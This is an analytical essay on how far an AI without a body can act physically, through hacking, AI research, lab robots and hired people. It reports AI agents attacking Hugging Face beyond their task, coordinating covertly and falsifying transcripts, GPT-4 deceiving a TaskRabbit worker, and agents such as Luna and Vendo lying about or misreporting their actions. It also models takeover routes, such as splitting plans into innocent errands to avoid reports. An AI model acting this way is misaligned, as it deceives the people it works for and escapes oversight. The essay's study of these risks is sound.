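Language models are strong evidence against the broadest version of the claim. Levent Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, which has never had a body. GPT-6 Astra matched the video-trained PhysBrain 1.5 at understanding physical scenes. Harnad's learner had only a dictionary, whereas these models learn from an enormous amount of writing and images produced by people with bodies. They seem to learn second-hand much of what people learn through their bodies.

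One can still defend the narrower claim that some bodily knowledge never gets into text or pictures. An experienced mechanic may know how tight a bolt should feel without being able to explain it. GDPval can't refute this claim, because it leaves out tasks that depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

A regulator doesn't have to settle the theoretical question, since a performance definition tests only whether a system can do the tasks. But if even a few tasks on a cognitive list require a body, a very high threshold includes an unstated physical requirement. The Statement on Superintelligence, with its "essentially all cognitive tasks", would then describe a system that can't be built until robotics advances.

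### Is seeing a cognitive task?

Visual perception is a weakness of current models, and definitions treat it inconsistently. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found that models are consistently weak at seeing things that people see easily, using 2,876 short questions on skills ranging from reading text in images to visual tracking.

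Hendrycks and colleagues count visual processing as cognitive, while *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* puts it on both sides of the line. The choice could decide whether a system meets a threshold. If perception also caused 73% of the failures behind the 86% average, disregarding those failures would raise the score to about 96%, enough to pass a 95% threshold. (Kelly and colleagues built their questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so perception may cause a smaller share of mistakes in ordinary work.)

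The case for counting perception as cognitive is strongest when somebody else supplies the image. People who work remotely interpret charts, photographs and drawings all day, and an AI that can't do this reliably can't replace them. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents often failed on the Remote Labor Index because they couldn't check their own work by looking or listening. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an attractive picture from an image generator to hide how crude its 3D model of a bathroom was.

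Perception becomes physical when the system itself has to touch something or move to a better viewpoint to get the information. By this test, a radiologist who reads a scan is doing a cognitive task, and a doctor who presses on a patient's abdomen is doing a physical one, even if both are looking for the same tumour.

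## What can an AI do through computers and connected machines alone?

A disembodied AI depends on people for chips and electricity, but once it is running, it can do many things without anyone's physical help. It can break into other computers, do AI research, and send commands to machines that people have already installed. The first two happen almost entirely in software. The commands have physical effects, but these are limited to what the machines can do.

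### Breaking into computers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a detailed outside account. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but on 8 July some of them found a way to exchange messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

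The attack was not part of their task. Many agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had reached each solution. As METR understands it, OpenAI never built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

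The agents also divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that took them often passed parts on to others. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the group. Agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. These figures are approximate because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the data.

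Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 so that they could secure their software. An attacker has to find a flaw and then work out how to exploit it, and the evidence differs for the two skills.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 at exploiting software flaws, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws on record across 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so the organisations may just have searched harder. Mythos Preview found one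 minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on these simulations. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview later completed one called Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Quinn reported for the news site Digit that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

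Human hackers have already caused physical damage through computers. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, wrecked perhaps a thousand centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. In 2014 Germany's information security agency reported that hackers had badly damaged a blast furnace at a steelworks. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours.

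These attacks did local damage, and none is known to have killed anyone. They relied on detailed knowledge of particular equipment. The Natanz plant's control network had no internet connection, so somebody probably carried Stuxnet in on a USB drive. In Ukraine, engineers restored power by closing the circuit breakers by hand at the substations. There is no well-documented case of an AI causing comparable damage on its own, and METR describes no physical damage from the Hugging Face attack. A more capable AI might overcome the cognitive obstacles, such as learning how a particular plant works, but it would still have trouble reaching an isolated network without someone's help.

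### Improving AI with AI

AI research needs very little physical work. A researcher thinks of a change to a training method, writes the code, runs it on chips in a distant data centre and reads the results on a screen. Somebody has to replace failed parts in the data centre whether a person or an AI designed the experiment.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers future systems that could handle the whole cycle of AI development. The loop would run like this:

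1. An AI system thinks of possible improvements to algorithms, training data or the tools around a model.
2. It writes the code for each idea and tests it.
3. The ideas that work go into a better system, which runs on the same chips.
4. The better system takes over the research and starts again.

A "software intelligence explosion" would occur if each round of software improvement made the next one faster. Whether that happens depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that the amount of research labour is proportional to the quality of the software, because the software does the research.

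A simplified version of the model shows what this implies. Let A be the quality of the software and E the total research done so far, and suppose that each doubling of E produces r doublings of A. Then, in suitable units:

A = E^r, and E grows by A per unit of time.

The proportional growth rate of E is therefore A ÷ E, or E^(r − 1). If r is above 1, research speeds up as E grows. If r is below 1, each improvement makes the next one so much harder that research slows down, even though the researchers keep getting better.

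The main objection is that ideas have to be tested, and tests need chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as one of the strongest arguments against an explosion. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that includes both inputs:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

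With a fixed number of chips, doubling labour raises progress by only about 46%. If research in the simplified model follows this formula, r must exceed about 1.8 (1 ÷ 0.55) for the loop to speed up. The table shows how long three successive doublings of software quality would take if the first took six months.

| r | If only labour matters | If chips matter too, and their number is fixed |
|---|---|---|
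| 2 | 6, 4.2 and 3.0 months | 6, 5.8 and 5.6 months |
| 1.5 | 6, 4.8 and 3.8 months | 6, 6.5 and 7.1 months |

When r is 1.5, the shortage of chips turns an explosion into a gradual slowdown. These values of r are only illustrations, and the formula could be wrong in either direction. A better researcher might need fewer experiments to reach the same result, which would weaken the objection. But extra labour may at some point become useless without more chips, whereas in the formula it always helps a little. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a forum post, says experts "disagree wildly" about how much AI workers would accelerate progress.

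### Is the loop already running?

AI already speeds up AI research at Anthropic, though people still take part. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

That estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a figure of 1.9 from an index of benchmark results, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may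 be slower.

METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.)

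Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimated how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. The calculation, in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, has three steps:

- Training compute also drives progress, and it isn't growing any faster than before. For AI capabilities to improve twice as fast, software must therefore improve more than twice as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
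- Experiments need compute as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in software progress, or four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the current figure to perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold. If these figures are roughly right, both sides of the compute argument have some support. A tenfold increase in labour has only doubled the rate of progress, so other inputs do limit progress, but it has still accelerated.

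Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more chips for their experiments. AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once those chips are counted. On this view, limiting research compute would be an effective way to slow the loop.

AI progress also depends on physical work because it relies partly on a growing supply of chips. Forethought assumes that half of recent AI progress came from using more compute and half from better software. If the supply of chips stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to maintain the same overall pace. An AI could design new chips and plan new data centres, but somebody would still have to build the factories, lay the cables and connect the power.

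### Running laboratories and robots

A general model can also do physical work by giving instructions to machines. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a cloud laboratory, where robots carry out experiments that customers send in as software instructions. They aimed to make a protein more cheaply using the contents of cells instead of living cells.

GPT-5 analysed the data, proposed hypotheses and designed each round of experiments. The laboratory's machines dispensed liquids, kept the mixtures at the right temperature and measured how brightly they glowed, since the protein was fluorescent. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 different mixtures in six rounds. The work took six months, according to R&D World.

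*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the cost per gram of protein fell 40% below the previous best and the yield per litre rose 27%. The higher yield alone would have cut the cost per gram by only about 21% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.27), so the cost per litre must also have fallen, by about 24%. Staff still prepared the chemicals and supplies and loaded and unloaded them. This was a small part of the work, but the experiments couldn't have continued without it.

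The laboratory suited the AI well because moving measured amounts of liquid between standard containers is repetitive, and Ginkgo had already built machines to do it. Robots that work outside such laboratories are harder to direct.

In August 2025 Anthropic divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked them to program robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team that could use Claude took about half as long as the other, according to Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025). Only that team made substantial progress towards getting a robot to fetch a ball by itself.

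The company then removed the people. In the follow-up, which Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026), in *Project Fetch*, describe, Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone with the same kind of robot. It had to connect to the robot's sensors, write programs to control it, detect objects and find its way around. AI Beat's *Project Fetch Phase Two* (2026) gives the total times for the four tasks that everyone completed:

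| Who programmed the robot | Time |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone, 2026 | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| People with Claude Opus 4.1, 2025 | 181 minutes |
| People without an AI model, 2025 | 361 minutes |

Claude was about 19 times as fast as the faster team, though experienced roboticists would presumably have narrowed the gap. Benzinga reported that Claude could get the robot into position to push the ball, but still couldn't control the push accurately enough to bring it back. Anthropic says language models are far from having solved robotics.

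Clumsy machines aren't the only obstacle. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models could direct a simple household robot asked to pass the butter. Andon Labs, which ran the test, split the job into smaller tasks and left out the fine movements that a separate model would normally control. For comparison, people steered the robot from a computer in the same way as the models did (Andon Labs, *LLM robots can't pass butter*).

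People averaged 95%, while the best model scored 40%. Since both used the same robot, the robot's poor physical skill can't explain the difference. The models had the most trouble planning multi-step movements and understanding what people needed, which are largely cognitive problems. Much stronger models have appeared since October 2025, and Opus 4.7's success at navigation suggests the gap may have narrowed, but the two experiments used different tasks. Other work on language models that direct robots has followed, including 2026 projects by Anthropic and Waddle Labs cited in *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on MIT's website.

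### What a cognitive threshold would catch

Hacking and AI research clearly count as both cognitive tasks and remote or computer-based tasks. Directing machines is only partly cognitive, because it can involve steering a gripper as well as designing an experiment.

Even when a skill is on the list, a system can have that skill long before it meets the threshold. If hacking and AI research were two of 70 equally weighted cognitive domains, a system that was superhuman at both and useless at everything else would score about 3%. Real systems are much broader, but they too can have serious effects while well short of a high threshold. GPT-5 ran the protein experiments despite scoring 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, and about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face although no one had shown that they could match people at "essentially all cognitive tasks".

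A purely cognitive threshold would therefore cover a broadly superhuman system that could hack, do AI research or direct machines, but it might miss an earlier system that was already dangerously good at one of these tasks. Adding physical tasks would mean that systems reach the threshold even later.

Triggers for particular abilities avoid this problem. ControlAI's draft bill names both cyberattack and automated AI research, and Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for the speed of progress. According to Cotra, a developer meets this threshold when AI capabilities improve, or the developer expects them to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what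 it had observed from current ones. The test does not depend on whether a model can handle objects or how many other tasks it can do.

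## How well can an AI act through people?

An AI without a body can ask people to carry, build or deliver things for it. On the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by two MIRI researchers, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* argues that an AI could get help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or simply asking. It compares such an AI to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. ControlAI's draft bill treats work that people do at an AI's direction as the AI's own, but that doesn't ensure the work will succeed.

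For people to serve as an AI's hands, the AI has to manage four steps:

1. Get someone to agree.
2. Pay or otherwise reward them.
3. Guide the work well enough that it succeeds.
4. Keep them at it without anyone stopping the operation.

A failure at any step can ruin the plan. If each of the four steps worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan would work about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The evidence is much stronger for the first step than for the other three.

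### Getting people to agree

In text conversations, AI now persuades people better than human experts do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The table shows how much each group of human persuaders changed people's opinions, compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and how much more the AI changed them.

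| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards 43 of them trained against the AI that had beaten them, but they didn't improve significantly, and the AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

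The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the trained debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims changed more minds, and the accuracy of the claims made little difference. The AI's lead might therefore be smaller over the phone, where 294 words take about two minutes to say.

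Changing someone's opinion is easier than getting them to act, so the fourth experiment measured donations. People talked by text with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for Save the Children, and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

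That is real behaviour, but it required little of people and took a few seconds. Asking someone to spend a Saturday moving crates for a stranger is a bigger request, and none of the four experiments tested anything like it.

The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. This wouldn't matter to an AI that needed help for an afternoon, but one that needed the same helper for a year would have to keep persuading them or pay them.

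Covert persuasion is much weaker than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these people to three groups for another eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

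Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the covert effect was detectable but only about a tenth of the open one (0.034 versus 0.36 standard deviations).

Part of the reason is that basic income seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40% of the group still never saw basic income mentioned. If those people were unaffected, the effect on the rest was about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.6). That is still less than a sixth of the open effect, so passing remarks evidently do little even when people see them.

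This is reassuring for elections but less so here, because an AI that needs a physical task done can ask someone to do it. If the request seems ordinary, the AI may not have to persuade them. If Anyone Builds It mentions a language model that inadvertently caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist.

### Hiring people

The best-known case of an AI recruiting a person dates from 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested what the model could do with some help. GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots, so it messaged a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

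OpenAI described the exchange in its GPT-4 technical report, and it became famous as an example of deception. It is weaker evidence that an AI can get physical work done, because the worker did the job on a screen and a researcher had to operate the site for GPT-4, which couldn't use a web browser.

RentAHuman, a marketplace where AI agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world, opened in February 2026. Its homepage advertises more than 787,000 profiles but doesn't give the number of completed jobs. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reported more than 11,000 job ads.

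The site's records showed far less activity. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all the public job posts on 20 February and found 303. The homepage put the number at 12,049 that day, which was exactly the total number of places for workers in those posts. A single post could offer up to 500 places. Semafor's figure may also have counted places rather than posts.

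RentAHuman listed 37 of the 303 posts as completed, but 35 of those had no record of a worker. Only about a third of the posts came through channels meant for software, and people could have written some of those too. More than 90% of the posts allowed remote work, even though the site's selling point is that people can do physical tasks.

The German newspaper *Die Zeit* reached a similar conclusion, according to Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026). Christopher Helm, a researcher who downloaded the site's unprotected data, found zero bookings on every profile. More than 400,000 of the 500,000 profiles were duplicates, and two-thirds of the rest contained no further information, which leaves at most about 33,000 that an employer could have used. (Artificial Studio sells AI tools and gives the newspaper's findings second-hand, but they fit Mehta and Deshkumar's.)

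The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents* describes a *WIRED* reporter who offered to work for AI agents at $5 an hour and earned nothing in two days. One agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, and when he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

Some jobs probably did take place. Semafor mentions an agent helping to run a convention that noticed beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. RentAHuman's later projects include an AI-managed laundromat, according to the company's own description on its page at Y Combinator, a startup investor. The description contains no results.

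Many people will apply to work for an employer they know nothing about. On RentAHuman, the median job post drew 29 applications within two weeks, at a median price of $25 per worker. But in its first weeks, RentAHuman lacked employers, human or AI, who followed through.

### A shop and a party

AI agents have done better when a company has supported them. In spring 2026 Andon Labs, which also ran the butter-passing test, opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and put an AI agent named Luna in charge. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit.

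Luna advertised jobs, interviewed candidates and hired staff. One employee, Felix Johnson, told NBC News that he was wary at first because the job site was full of AI scams, but the interview impressed him. The employees prepare the shop and deal with customers, who can also speak to Luna on a corded phone.

Luna also got employees' schedules wrong and placed large orders that the shop didn't need. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, adds that Luna lied about what it had done, watched its workers and, because of a system error, tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

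Andon Labs, not Luna, legally employs the two full-time workers and guarantees their pay (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). The company also has an AI-run café in Sweden, which passed a government labour inspection. These businesses are the best evidence that an AI can recruit people and direct physical work over weeks or months. But Andon Labs supplied the money and the legal identity, and it had a strong interest in the experiment succeeding.

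Agents without a budget have managed less. In 2025 four of them, in an experiment called AI Village, tried to gather 100 people to celebrate a story they had written. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes what happened:

- **The venue.** OpenAI's model o3 invented a budget, and over 26 days the agents sent eight emails to venues. One replied with a price of $7,500, which they didn't have. AI Digest eventually told them to pick a park.
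- **The guests.** o3 also invented a mailing list of 93 people. All four agents spent four days looking for it, although several people told them it had never existed.
- **The host.** Claude Sonnet 3.7 asked on Twitter for someone to run the event, and a volunteer named Larissa Schiavo agreed. AI Digest provided a person to film it.

On 18 June, 23 people came. They read the story, voted on how it should continue and ate pizza left over from a nearby running group.

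The agents paid nobody, so money isn't always necessary if the request is pleasant enough. They also depended on people for non-physical tasks. They couldn't make phone calls, and picture puzzles and text-message checks often stopped them from opening accounts. Models have improved so much since then that the confusion over the mailing list is weak evidence about current ones. However, a more intelligent agent still won't have a passport, and identity checks are as much a legal and commercial obstacle as a technical one.

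### Guiding the work

Much manual work depends on tacit skill, know-how that is hard to explain, such as a mechanic's feel for how tight a bolt should be. People usually learn it through practice, often while someone watches and corrects their movements. An AI that communicates by text can tell a novice what to do and in what order, but it may not find out that the novice is holding the tool badly, because the novice doesn't know to mention it.

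The best test so far is a laboratory study that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran for Active Site, a research organisation, and describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, and gave 77 of them the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus, without being taught how. The models ran without the filters that screen for dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the result.

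| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The AI made no significant difference to completion. The largest gap for any single task was in growing cells. It was not quite significant by the usual standard (p = 0.059), but it was significant among participants who attended nearly every session.

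With only nine people completing the core tasks, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also tracked progress through 22 stages, and more of the AI group than the internet group reached each stage except one. AI seems to have helped novices get started and make progress, and it may have helped them finish.

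Tacit skill probably explains part of this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, and a video can show what a person's hands are doing. But the models also often recommended the wrong materials in one task, which is a failure of knowledge that better models could correct.

AI helps novices more with computer-based tasks than with physical ones. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. These tests also differed from the physical tasks in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the physical work itself.

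Both the models and the setting limit how far the trial's result applies. Much stronger models have appeared since the summer of 2025, and a model watching through a camera could correct mistakes the novice hadn't noticed. Repair and assembly may also suit AI guidance better than biology does. A wobbling shelf reveals a mistake at once, whereas a laboratory mistake may take days to appear. Only trials of repair and assembly could show how much the AI adds there.

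But an AI can hire someone who already has the skill, as most employers do, instead of teaching a novice. A competent electrician needs to be told where the socket should go, but not how to install it. The AI then only has to describe the result it wants and check the finished work, and both are mostly cognitive tasks.

Current agents have trouble when they have many tasks to track. Before a conference, about 25 *Fortune* journalists asked Vendo, another of Andon Labs' agents, to buy things for attendees. Vendo lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. According to Lichtenberg, Andon Labs' chief executive said that agents are very good at a single task but get overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

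### Keeping people at it

Hiring skilled people creates another problem, because they are more likely to recognise what a dangerous project is for. A biologist who receives an odd order from an unknown client may ask questions that a student wouldn't think of.

An AI could try to prevent this by keeping its workers ignorant. On RentAHuman, 300 of the 303 posts labelled the employer as human, including every post that came through a software channel, so workers could not reliably tell who they were working for. They also saw only their own task. One job was to hand a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Others were to phone a public library and send the answers to a web address. Neither errand looks sinister, and a worker could do either without learning its purpose.

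Dividing a project into innocent errands makes refusal less likely, but it requires more workers and more coordination. It also gives more people a chance to notice something. A simple model shows how much the number of workers matters. Suppose an AI approaches people one at a time. Each of them agrees to help with probability p, reports the request to somebody who can stop the operation with probability q, or does neither. The AI finds its first helper before anyone reports it with probability p ÷ (p + q), and finds k helpers with that probability raised to the power k. If p is 10%, its chances are:

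| Chance that a person reports it | 1 helper needed | 3 helpers | 10 helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 91% |
| 1% | 91% | 75% | 39% |
| 10% | 50% | 13% | 0.1% |

These probabilities are invented, and the model assumes that helpers never change their minds and that one report is enough to stop the plan, though the police might ignore it. Still, a plan that needs ten people is feasible if the requests look harmless, but it is almost certain to fail if people are as likely to report the requests as to help.

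Marketplaces can also screen for suspicious requests. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules, such as flagging any post that moved the conversation or payment to another service. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 posts, only one of which was harmless. RentAHuman had no such screening at the time. A careful employer could avoid these rules by rewording its posts, so they would mostly catch carelessly written ones.

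The law also makes it harder for an AI to act through people. An AI can't be anyone's legal employer, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that the agents on RentAHuman usually work for a company or a developer. Investigators can hold that company or developer responsible, which gives people a reason to supervise their agents. An AI acting without its developer's knowledge would have nobody to sign contracts or open bank accounts, so it would need a false identity or a human accomplice. Workers who knowingly help with a crime also risk prison, so they will probably want much more than $25.

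Workers will also leave if the employer doesn't pay. One of the two researchers applied for a job on RentAHuman that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but the employer never accepted the application or paid. An AI might get unpaid work from each person once this way, but not from someone it needs for months.

The comparison with imprisoned crime bosses is weakest at this fourth step. Such a boss usually has a reputation, trusted deputies outside and people who will hurt anyone who talks. An AI would start with none of these, though it might have devoted users. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model known for flattering people, so many users demanded its return that some OpenAI researchers were surprised. But demanding a chatbot's return carries little risk, and nobody has tested whether such users would take serious risks for it.

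### What greater capability would change

Many of the failures at these steps were cognitive. The problems with Luna's schedules, Vendo's lost orders and the search for an imaginary mailing list were failures of memory, planning and honesty about what had happened. A system that outperformed people at nearly every cognitive task would, almost by definition, rarely make such mistakes. It would presumably also write better instructions and notice workers' mistakes sooner.

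It is less clear how much intelligence would help with the other obstacles. A novice still needs practice to learn manual skills, however good the teacher is. Banks still ask for identification, although a skilled forger or hacker might get past the check. Defenders would probably have capable AI too, and could use it to look for patterns across thousands of small jobs. The persuasion experiments do not show that a more intelligent system could talk people into anything, because they measured opinions and donations of up to £1, and the AI's advantage came largely from sending more information faster.

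If Anyone Builds It suggests that a superintelligence might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. A plan that small would be much easier to keep secret: in the model above, with a 1% chance of a report, the AI would find two helpers 83% of the time. But the two assistants would have to do work that 95% of the AI-assisted novices in Active Site's trial failed to complete in eight weeks, and that trial covered only part of what a real attack would involve. The AI would have to either give far better guidance than the models of 2025 could or find two experts who didn't understand, or didn't mind, what they were making. No experiment has shown that an AI can do either, though no one has tested whether the strongest current models can give such guidance.

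## Does dependence on people for physical work limit the danger?

An AI that has recruited helpers for a plan still relies on many people who don't know about the plan, including those who run power stations, repair cables and make chips. In 2023 the journalist Timothy B. Lee used this dependence to argue against fears of an AI takeover in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, published in Understanding AI.

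Lee expects AI to eventually match and perhaps surpass people at cognitive tasks, but he doubts that this would give an AI control of the world. Few if any robots can fix an overhead power line, repair an underground cable or replace a failing server, and robots need people to repair them too. If everyone at Google, Amazon, AT&T and Verizon died, he writes, the internet would quickly stop, along with any AI connected to it, so an AI that wiped out humanity with a virus would also destroy itself.

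AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* (TAI stands for transformative AI) makes the same argument about chips. The processors that run AI last about five to seven years. Only a few companies can do each step of making new ones, and their engineers learn much of what they know through apprenticeship. An AI could try to learn all of this first, but it would have to practise to be sure it could manage. It would be much easier for people to notice this practice than to discover that the AI was hiding its goals.

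Nobody has counted how many people it takes to sustain today's AI systems. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate between Ajeya Cotra and Lee, Cotra guesses tens of millions, and Lee agrees. He points out that these people can't all live in one place. If a factory needs metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines can't.

### Does intelligence bring power?

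Lee also argues that brilliant plans are hard to carry out in the physical world. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that nuclear fission could make a bomb, but he couldn't build one alone. He drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, and the resulting project employed tens of thousands of people. When the bombs were ready in 1945, President Truman decided what to do with them.

In *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Understanding AI's review of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Lee adds that chess is a poor model for such a conflict. Chess players can see the whole board and start with equal forces. A rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies, and it would have to run slow experiments to test its ideas. People could also ask other AI models for advice, so the rogue AI would have to outwit people helped by the second-best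 AI.

Replying to comments on Understanding AI, Lee imagined an AI that had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers and wanted to build a robot army. A large factory needs a permit in most of the developed world, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The builders would work out what they were making, and some would report it. On a remote island, the AI would first have to build a port and an airport, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could produce rifles, but Lee doubted that they could produce enough heavy weapons to win a world war.

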